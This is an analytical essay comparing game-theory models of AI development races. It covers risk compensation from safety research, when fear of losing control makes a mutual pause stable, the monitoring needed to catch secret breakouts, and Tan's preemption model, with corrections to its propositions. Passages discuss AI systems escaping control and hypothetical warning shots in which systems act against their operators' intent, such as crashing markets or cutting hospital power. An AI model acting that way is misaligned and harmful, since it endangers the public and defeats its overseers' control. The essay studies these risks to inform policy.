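The outcome depends on how much performance the companies still have to gain. If they are so close to the limit that further gains would be prohibitively expensive, cheaper safety always lowers the total risk. If they have been holding back, small safety advances may not lower the risk until safety becomes cheap enough for them to reach that limit. Modeling Cooperation adds that the limit might move if safety advances help researchers develop new technology, which would bring back some risk compensation.

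Total risk can rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It would require a safety advance that helps at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding who wins. This conclusion is more reassuring than that of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, though three researchers worked on both models.

In the extension of the 2013 game, the effect of a safety advance also depends on its type. Lowering *a* weakens the reason to be careful. Research that raised the shared ceiling on control, however, would leave precautions unchanged, so risk compensation would not offset any of the improvement.

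*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that even a laboratory without rivals can cancel out a safety improvement. After others have done an amount *S* of safety work, the laboratory chooses its level of capabilities, *C*. It survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*). Survival is worth *C* + *k* and a catastrophe is worth 0, so *k* is the value of surviving without AI. The laboratory does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or no capabilities at all if *S* is below *k*.

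If *k* is 1 and *S* is 1, the laboratory builds nothing and is certain to survive. If *S* doubles to 2, the laboratory sets *C* to 1 and its chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. At *S* = 4 the chance is 47 per cent, and with still more safety work it approaches 37 per cent. Safety work of this kind reduces the risk of adding capabilities, so the laboratory adds more of them. If life without AI were no better than a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of survival would be 37 per cent however much safety work others did. If the laboratory also believed others had done twice as much safety work as they had, its chance of survival would be 14 per cent.

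This result assumes that more capabilities always bring proportionally more benefit. The post's author considers that unrealistic and expects a U-shaped relationship in most cases, where safety work first lowers the chance of survival and later raises it. For example, if flying had remained as dangerous as it was for the Wright brothers, nobody would have died in an airliner, because nobody would have flown in one. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.

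One commenter on the post objects that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" and sees none among AI developers. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, and safety work simply helps. In the terms of the 2013 game, the commenter thinks developers are already taking no precautions, where the risk equals *a*. The post's author agrees that there was little restraint at the time of writing, but thinks there is a good chance this will change.

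Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and studies of NASCAR racing reportedly found a large effect. Many other studies found little or none. The post suggests that people may take years to adjust, which would make the effect hard to measure, and that they usually offset only part of a safety improvement.

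Models from 2025 and 2026 also give different results on when safety measures backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it to particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) doesn't find this effect in a model that includes competition and bargaining further down the supply chain, and attributes the earlier result to leaving them out. Both papers study regulation rather than beliefs, but their conflicting results are another reason to be cautious about a reversal that appears in a single model.

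Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. Whether it also makes the arrival more dangerous depends on whether the market exceeds a critical size.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a lower hazard favours racing, and firms become much less safe if it tips them from pacing into racing. Firms run no risk while they stay exactly level with safety research, but if they race forever, disaster is certain eventually. At a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within 50 years is 63 per cent. Faster safety research, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms can keep advancing without outrunning it, but they may still race even if the research moves almost as fast as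 they can.

These models suggest directing safety work at the systems that cautious developers are about to deploy. Other things being equal, *Notes on risk compensation* recommends improving the safety of medium-capability systems more than that of the high-capability ones developers are holding back. Stafford and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers might sometimes work on a less powerful version of a weapon, to encourage states to use it as a substitute. They also suggest sometimes delaying the sharing of safety results until these are good enough to reduce the danger substantially.

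### If better methods also remove the speed penalty

In the analysis so far, precautions slow a team down by the same amount however safe the technology is. But better safety methods might also make precautions quicker, which would give teams less reason to cut them.

We can add this to the game by letting φ be the head start a team gains by dropping all its precautions, which the 2013 game sets to 1. A team's score becomes *c* − φ*s*, and a small cut ε in precautions now changes the winner with probability φε/μ. In equilibrium, the winner's chance of control is *a*μ/(φ*en*), up to a maximum of 1, as long as the teams still take some precautions. The total risk falls if a new method reduces the speed penalty φ by a larger proportion than it reduces the danger of cutting corners.

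In the starting example, a method that lowered *a* from 1 to 0.8 without affecting speed would raise the risk from 50 to 60 per cent. If it also lowered φ to 0.8, the risk would stay at 50 per cent. If it instead halved φ, precautions would rise to 0.75 and the risk would fall to 20 per cent. With φ at 0.4 or below, the teams would take full precautions.

The objection is therefore right about methods that save enough time. Jensen and colleagues use the term safety tax for the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe, and their model allows this tax to be zero or negative. They mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. But they point out that a company can still face a tax because of how it uses its technology. Letting the same car drive itself on city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful, but also makes any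 given level of safety more expensive.

In their model, the tax also affects what developers do with cheaper computing power. Spending computing power on safety improves it, but more capable systems are harder to make safe. When developers are identical and get equally strong returns from spending on safety and on performance, cheaper computing power makes them less safe if a 1 per cent rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1 per cent, and safer if the reduction is smaller.

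A change of belief about the danger alone has no such benefit. A team that becomes convinced that careless development is less dangerous lowers its estimate of *a*. Its tests still take as long as before, so φ stays the same and the pressure to skip them grows.

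## How much fear of losing control makes a pause stable

Teams in the 2013 game can choose how many precautions to take, but they cannot agree to hold back. Three later models give two players that option. We can therefore ask how likely a loss of control has to seem before mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither side would gain by abandoning it while the other holds back.

The models define restraint differently. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that holds back develops AI at an ordinary pace instead of an accelerated one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses takes full precautions, but somebody still ends up with superintelligence. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means nobody builds superintelligence.

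### The price of acceleration in the RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon wrote their model for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that diverts resources from reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

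| Payoff to one country | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| It accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This higher chance adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the country's expected payoff, but accelerating also reduces that payoff by *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if *c* is larger than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

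If loss of control is the only catastrophe at stake, *c* is the risk that acceleration adds, multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that *x* is 0.3, *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and the loss is 20. The head start is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which an added risk of 8 per cent would cancel out. At an added risk of 5 per cent, a country whose rival holds back expects 6.6 from accelerating and 6 from holding back too. At 10 per cent, it expects only 5.6 from accelerating.

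The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 2, believing in an added risk of 2 per cent would be enough to make a pause stable. If a lone accelerating country came first nine times out of ten instead of seven, the countries would need to believe in an added risk of 16 per cent.

Passing the threshold doesn't remove the other equilibrium, since matching a rival that has accelerated still gains 1.6. But greater fear reduces how much trust restraint requires. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if its confidence that the rival will too is at least 8 per cent divided by the added risk. It needs to be 80 per cent sure of its rival at an added risk of 10 per cent, 50 per cent sure at 16 per cent, and 20 per cent sure at 40 per cent.

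### If the race lasts many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives, which happens with the same probability, *k*, in each round. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress.

Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Let *f* be the extra interim return per round that a country earns by accelerating alone. Mutual restraint is then stable if

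*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *f*(1 − *k*)/*k*.

The factor (1 − *k*)/*k* is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives, so small returns per round add up. If *k* is 10 per cent and *f* is 0.1, a hundredth of the value of coming first, the threshold in the example rises from 8 to 12.5 per cent. If *k* is 2 per cent, it rises to 32.5 per cent. Countries that expect a long race therefore have to be more afraid before they give up the profits of speed. If the baseline pace earned 0.1 more per round, perhaps because customers preferred reliable products, the threshold would fall to 3.5 per cent when *k* is 10 per cent.

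Restraint is much easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If interim returns are equal, mutual restraint is stable when *c* exceeds *k*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *k* at 10 per cent, the threshold in the example falls from 8 to 0.8 per cent. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round, in which AGI probably won't arrive, and it starts a dangerous race that lasts until AGI does.

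The threshold of 0.8 per cent applies if the rival notices after a single round. It rises to 3.3 per cent if the rival takes five rounds to notice, and to 5.2 per cent if it takes ten. If the rival never notices, the threshold is back to 8 per cent.

The threat also works only if the race has no fixed end. If the game in each round is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries know which round is the last, they will accelerate in that round whatever happened before. No threat can then restrain them in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both countries accelerate from the start.

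*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in which the equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual sabotage. In this model, repeated play makes the contest less stable, as do the prospect of a "wonder weapon" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation can appear when the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

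### When a pause means that nobody builds

Vaughn Papenhausen's *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (August 2026) responds to two arguments against a treaty. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that an agreement would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it and race to superintelligence. Hunter Ash argued on social media that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them and so can retaliate if attacked, whereas a country that has refrained from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that an agreement could hold only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

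In Papenhausen's model, each side receives 0 if both pause. A side that builds alone is certain to win the race. Winning with a controlled system is worth *W*, and losing to a rival's controlled system is worth −*W*. The winner loses control with probability *p*, in which case both sides receive −*D*.

A side that builds while its rival pauses expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is less than the 0 it would get by pausing if *pD* is more than (1 − *p*)*W*, so a mutual pause is stable when

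*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side can't lose if its rival pauses. Papenhausen concludes that the fear of losing never turns this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean that a side must be surer its rival will pause before pausing itself. With *D* at 9*W* and a 20 per cent chance of doom, a side needs to be 44 per cent sure. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62 per cent sure. Ash's worry is therefore a reason against trusting a rival, even though it doesn't change the threshold.

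In Papenhausen's model, stopping is worth the same however controllable the technology is, so a government that expects a 30 per cent chance of losing control even with full precautions has a reason to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' 2013 game, the same belief would change nothing if both states shared it. A paused race still produces a winner there, and the 70 per cent ceiling on the chance of keeping control applies to both states, so it cancels out.

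Commenters on the post mostly questioned the payoffs. One pointed out that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could use all the resources in reach for its own values. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers weigh outcomes this way, but said leaders could have a more personal motive for fast progress, which might let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that most government officials don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected decision-makers to start taking life extension seriously at about the same time as existential risk, because both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

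The same commenter argued that losing might not be so bad, because a rival is unlikely to wipe out the losers and may share many of their values. Papenhausen agreed and noted that if a loss is smaller than the gain from winning, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the chance of doom is very low. With *D* at 9*W* and a loss half the size of a win, they prefer the race when that chance is below about 2.7 per cent, while the 10 per cent threshold stays the same.

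Another commenter proposed a game in which everybody dies if anybody builds. This is the harmony game, which Papenhausen's model reaches only if doom is certain. Papenhausen added that this changes if the loser's system can also cause doom. Suppose both systems are equally likely to escape, independently of each other, and an escape by the loser's system is just as deadly as one by the winner's. A side that joins a race then adds a second source of danger. If *D* is 9*W*, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once the chance of doom per system passes about 11 per cent. If the loser's escaped system is only half as likely to be deadly, the threshold is 22 per cent.

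Abraham and colleagues list a similar possibility among the limitations of their model, in which a second accelerating country adds no risk. If the second country added as much risk as the first, mutual acceleration would stop being an equilibrium at 8 per cent, the same level at which mutual restraint becomes stable. Whether fear can end a race without trust therefore depends heavily on how much risk the second country adds.

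### Pausing together and pausing alone

Roussel and colleagues calculate separate thresholds for these two kinds of pause. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. The 15 per cent danger of racing corresponds to a safety level *s* of 0.85.

Racing also gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses, measured by *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is how noisy the contest is. If the two states are equally capable, the one that races wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*B*)), which is 82 per cent when *s* is 0.85 and σ is 0.1.

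Let *L* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

*C* ≥ *L* × *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

A state whose rival races does best to pause anyway if

*C* ≥ *L* × *sW*(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If the two states are equal and *W* is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each, because each has an even chance of a safe win. A state that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls below 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is the best choice only when *C* exceeds about 8.9.

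These thresholds separate three of the four strategic worlds that Roussel and colleagues describe. Below 1.6, in Preemption, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires a gap in capability. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent. Once *C* passes about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard stops racing only when *C* passes about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. When *C* is 2, this carries about a 6 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.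 Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. A clear lead can therefore solve the trust problem that equal states face, because the laggard knows the leader will pause.

A smaller prize makes both kinds of pause easier. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A noisier contest has a similar effect because racing then gives a less reliable advantage. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

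The effect of the safety level is less obvious. The table returns to equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Safety level when racing, *s* | Lone racer's chance of winning | Mutual pause stable above | Pausing alone best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62% | *C* = 2.9 | *C* = 5.2 |
| 0.85 | 82% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 0.70 | 95% | *C* = 0.6 | *C* = 21.3 |

As racing becomes more dangerous, a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain, but pausing alone becomes harder to justify. In this model, a state can always move faster by accepting less safety. At a safety level of 0.70, a state that pauses alone has only a 5 per cent chance of winning the prize. Its caution can prevent a disaster only if it wins, so pausing alone hardly reduces the danger.

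Beliefs about the danger can change without any change in speed. If we raise only the danger and keep a lone racer's chance of winning at 82 per cent, both thresholds fall.

| Believed danger of racing | Mutual pause stable above | Pausing alone best above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* = 6.8 | *C* = 32.1 |
| 15% | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 30% | *C* = 0.3 | *C* = 3.1 |

A government that learns racing is more dangerous than it thought has more reason to pause, both with its rival and alone. But learning of a faster, riskier way to build the system may give it less reason to pause alone.

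### The three models with the same stakes

Abraham and colleagues' 8 per cent, Papenhausen's 10 per cent and Roussel and colleagues' cost of 1.6 are based on different payoffs. To compare the models, suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0, a disaster −4 and a mutual pause 0.5 in all three. A disaster is then nine times as far below a mutual pause as a safe win is above it, as in Papenhausen's main example. Suppose also that a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time in Abraham and colleagues' model and in Roussel and colleagues'. The loss in Abraham and colleagues' model is 5, the difference between a safe win and a disaster.

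| Model | Danger at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Danger at which pausing alone becomes best | Trust needed at a danger of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | 6.4% | Never | 42% |
| Roussel and colleagues | 7.8% | 26% | 31% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | 10% | 100% | 63% |

The models have similar thresholds for how much fear of losing control makes a mutual pause stable. The threshold is highest in Papenhausen's model because a lone builder always wins, which makes breaking the pause more tempting. It is lowest in the model by Abraham and colleagues because acceleration endangers both countries even if the careful one comes first.

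The severity of a disaster matters much more. If a disaster were no worse than a rival's victory, the threshold in the same models would be about 32, 39 and 50 per cent. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction must therefore think losing control is several times more likely before it will keep to a pause than one that considers extinction much worse.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an example in which stability also depends on the chance of winning. If the chance of doom is at least 10 per cent and victory is worth at most 1.5, an agreement is stable when a side that breaks it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. These numbers fit a comparison in which the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and doom are worth 0, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. On that reading, a chance of doom above one third would keep the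 agreement stable even if a side that broke it were certain to win.

The models differ far more on pausing alone than on pausing together. In all three, when the danger is between about 10 and 26 per cent, a mutual pause can be stable, but a player that expects its rival to race does best to race too. So both players may race even when both are afraid enough to stop.

### Knowing that the other side is afraid

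Suppose that two governments in the RAND example each believe that acceleration adds a 12 per cent risk. Each will keep to a pause if it is at least about 67 per cent sure that the other will too. A government that puts the added risk at only 5 per cent accelerates whatever it expects others to do. So if one of the two thinks there is an even chance that its rival puts the risk that low, it can be at most 50 per cent sure that the rival will pause, and it accelerates.

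The problem remains if only one government learns what the other believes. If its intelligence service discovers that the rival is also afraid and puts the risk at 12 per cent, the rival may still think there is an even chance that the first government is unworried, and accelerate for that reason. The first government can work this out, so it accelerates too.

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Public statements, joint scientific assessments and shared test results can bring a belief closer to common knowledge than secret intelligence can. Abraham and colleagues build this condition into their model by giving both countries the same perceptions, and they argue that real countries would need ways to share information before their incentives could align. Roussel and colleagues expect that differences in what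 states believe, and in what they know about each other's beliefs, would affect whether pausing is rational.

Common knowledge of the danger determines what both sides would prefer, but it doesn't show either side what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues also call for verification.

Beliefs about control affect what verification has to achieve. In the RAND example with an added risk of 10 per cent, a country that sees its rival hold back will do the same, because its payoff is 6 if it holds back and 5.6 if it doesn't. The rival can predict this, so it can safely hold back first. Papenhausen similarly argues that a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement, strictly speaking, once each side is sure that the other will comply. At an added risk of 5 per cent, however, a country that sees its rival hold back will take advantage of it, so inspectors have to catch violations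 early enough for the other side to respond.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with assurance against secret projects as one of its main aims. Fudenberg and Koh show why secrecy matters less when the hazard is greater. In their model, firms can develop new capabilities in private for a fixed time before deploying them, so a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short this delay is. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay. Joint racing is an equilibrium however short the delay.

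### How long inspectors have to catch a breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause needs when each country would gain by secretly breaking it. In the paper's main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that doesn't respond to its rival's breakout receives 0.6. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the pause depends on the threat to restart the race if inspectors find a violation in time.

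A country that cheats receives a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it 32 per cent of the time, its average payoff from cheating drops to 2.5. Monitoring at that level can deter a breakout, even though an attempted breakout would still have a 68 per cent chance of success.

In Gan's scenario, a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. The stock of AI chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. One that starts after 24 months would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors then have less time to find it and have to look harder, which costs more. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to nearly 32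 months, whereas doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

The more alike the countries are, the sooner the follower catches up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at Gan's baseline cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the game, overtaking a paused leader is also decisive in itself, even though in the same scenario, once the pause ended, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first.

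Countries' beliefs about control affect how long such an agreement can last, because the benefit of avoiding a dangerous race has to cover the cost of monitoring. Gan's example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in an open race. If both countries believed the chance was 30 per cent and nothing else changed, the pause would stop being supportable within six months. If they believed it was 50 per cent, the pause would still be supportable after 24 months.

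Above about 53 per cent, the agreement breaks down for the opposite reason. An open race would then be worth less to a country than the 0.6 it receives by letting its rival break out, so a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would no longer deter it.

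## Why racers may go ahead while expecting a loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), finance researcher David Tan models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes that a rival won't hold back, whereas models of a pause allow that it might. Tan concludes that the states will deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by doing so, and that a worse potential disaster does not deter them.

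### The leader and the follower

The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If the leader keeps control, AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Tan writes π for the probability that the leader keeps control, which is believed controllability. If control fails, each state loses *D*. The leader also pays a cost, *I*, to deploy. The expected payoffs are

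leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both, because a disaster harms both states equally whichever of them caused it. A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other removes the ruin term, which Tan calls the cancellation effect, and leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Each state therefore wants to deploy first once *V* passes the preemption threshold,

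*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

This says nothing about whether deployment is a good idea. The leader expects to gain, compared with a world in which nobody deploys, only if *V* also passes the survival threshold,

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this range expects deploying to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed, but it expects to do even worse if its rival deploys first.

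Suppose *I* is 1, *S* is 0, *D* is 10 and π is 0.5. The preemption threshold is then 2 and the survival threshold is 12. If AGI is worth 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, so each state would rather lead. If *D* rises to 100, they expect −48 and −50, so leading is still better by 2.

### Why belief in control does not cancel

Now suppose both states believe that the chance of keeping control is only 0.1, and *D* is again 10. The preemption threshold rises from 2 to 10. If AGI is worth 6, a leader expects a payoff of −9.4 and a follower expects −9, so neither state wants to go first.

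| Believed chance of control, π | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,090 |

In the game that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, the size of the loss affects what teams choose, but a shared ceiling on control does not. Those teams choose how careful to be, so a worse disaster gives them more reason to take care. Tan's model has the opposite result because its states choose only who goes first, which doesn't affect the chance of disaster. Pessimism about control still affects their choice because it reduces the prize a leader can expect but not the cost of deploying.

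The effect depends entirely on that cost. If *I* were zero, the preemption threshold would be zero at any π above zero, and belief in control would cancel out too. With *I* at 1 and *S* at 0, a state wants to lead whenever π, the chance of control, is above 1/*V*. That is about 17 per cent for a prize of 6, but only 0.1 per cent for a prize of 1,000. Tan describes *I* as a sunk investment, but a cost that a state has already paid would not affect its decision to deploy. Only the money it still has to spend matters, and that may be small next to the prize once the system exists. Belief in control therefore still matters in the model, but in a race for an enormous prize, states would hold back only if they were almost certain of disaster.

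In Tan's model the chance of control also improves with time, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research progresses. If λ is 10 per cent a year and the prize stays at 6, a state that deploys as soon as leading is better than following will do so after 1.8 years, when the chance of disaster is still 83 per cent. A state with no rival would wait 11.6 years before it expected to gain from deploying. Doubling the speed of safety research would halve both waits but leave both risks unchanged, an extreme case of the risk compensation that other models produce. These dates are only illustrative. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the best date for deploying to future work.

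### Two corrections to the printed results

Tan's Proposition 2 gives the condition for the suicide region to exist. It should follow from requiring the preemption threshold to be the lower of the two:

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π) < (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *S*)π and subtracting *I* leaves *SI*/(1 − 2*S*) < (1 − π)*D*, and therefore

*D* > *SI*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)).

If the winner takes everything, any disaster creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, *D* has to exceed 1 for there to be a suicide region.

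The printed condition, *D* > (π*V*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*)/(1 − π), contains *V*, although neither threshold depends on *V*. When *S* is 0, it is the condition for a leader to expect a loss at one particular value of the prize. With a prize of 6, it requires *D* to exceed 4. But if *D* is 3, the thresholds are 2 and 5, so the region exists and the prize of 6 lies above it.

Tan correctly concludes that a worse disaster widens the region, but Proposition 3 has a sign error. The region's width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. When *D* rises by one unit, the preemption threshold stays the same and the survival threshold rises by (1 − π)/((1 − *S*)π), which is one unit in the example. The width therefore grows with *D*, whereas Proposition 3 has the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold growing.

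### If the rival might hold back

Tan's result conflicts with the models in which enough fear makes a pause stable. RAND treats acceleration as a choice for both countries. Tan's explanation is that RAND describes the time before a race, whereas once a race is under way, the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". In Tan's equations, if a state waits, its rival deploys at that same moment with the same chance of keeping control, and the waiting state becomes the follower. The equations include no payoff for neither state deploying.

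We can add one. Suppose both states get 0 if neither deploys, and each has an even chance of being the leader if both try to deploy. With a prize of 6 and the original numbers, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| State deploys | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt, so mutual restraint is stable.

Tan's two thresholds separate the games described in the first section. The game is harmony below the preemption threshold, a stag hunt in the suicide region and a prisoner's dilemma above the survival threshold. It stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *V* reaches 22, the point at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. Tan uses this figure as the benchmark for a social planner, who counts the disaster twice because it strikes both states.

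A larger *D* therefore widens the range in which states might deploy at an expected loss, as Tan says, but it also widens the range in which a pause would hold by the same amount. Which of the two happens depends on what each state expects its rival to do. With a prize of 6 and a *D* of 10, a state does better to wait if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that its rival will wait. That threshold rises to 67 per cent if *D* is 5 and falls to 2 per cent if *D* is 100.

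Belief in control has a similar effect.

| Believed chance of control | Trust in the rival needed to wait |
|---|---|
| 80% | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 48% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 10% | None |

In this version of the game, the size of the disaster is irrelevant only to a state that is completely certain its rival will deploy. A state that is 99 per cent certain would still wait if *D* were more than 202, about 34 times the prize. Tan describes the possible loss as unbounded, and the larger it is, the less doubt about the rival it takes to make a state wait.

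Tan makes the same point by comparing the race with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike in a nuclear standoff keeps the status quo, so Tan sets the value of waiting at 0. The threshold for a first strike is then (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with *D*. This is the survival threshold of the AGI race with *S* at 0, so the two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. That difference is why fear deters in the standoff but not in the race. Tan also expects that if monitoring showed a rival to be years from deployment, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and use the survival threshold, which depends on *D*. The incentive to preempt would return near the end of the race, when a laggard that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

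A race that has already begun does not by itself make firms keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are already developing AI, but they can slow down, watch what the rival does and speed up again. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and there are two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both keep to the pace of safety research. Two firms that start level with safety research expect 0.40 for each unit of current profit if they both keep to its pace, and 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead expects 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it would rather race.

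The hazard determines when this changes. Firms that slow together give up some of the profit growth they would get if both advanced. A firm that slows alone also lets its rival catch up, so it needs a greater danger to justify slowing. In the example, where the hazard is 0.9, pacing together becomes an equilibrium once the effective hazard reaches 0.5, and racing stops being one above 1. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, when the hazard is low enough for racing to remain a credible threat, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach if and only if both prefer pacing to racing. This threat would not work on the rival in Tan's model, which will deploy regardless of what the other state does.

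Tan also assumes that a state learns nothing by letting its rival go first. That is reasonable if nobody could recover from the first failure, but if they could, a state can benefit from waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make competing firms deploy too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are closely correlated. They also find that firms may wait longer than is best for their joint profits, to learn from their rivals' experiments.

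Tan's assumption fits a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy no matter what the government does. It fits less well in the years before deployment, when a rival may be watching for signs of restraint.

### Whether a warning shot would deter anybody

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would have little effect on the race by itself, although many people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan argues that the disaster would raise the players' estimate of *D*, which cancels. It could even speed up the race, Tan adds, if each state trusted its own control of AI more than its rival's.

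But an accident can also change what people believe about control. Tan gives three examples of warning shots: a trading agent that sets off a financial crash while maximising returns, a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen. In the first two, a system does something its operators did not intend, which is evidence about π. The third is misuse, which is weaker evidence about whether developers can control what they build.

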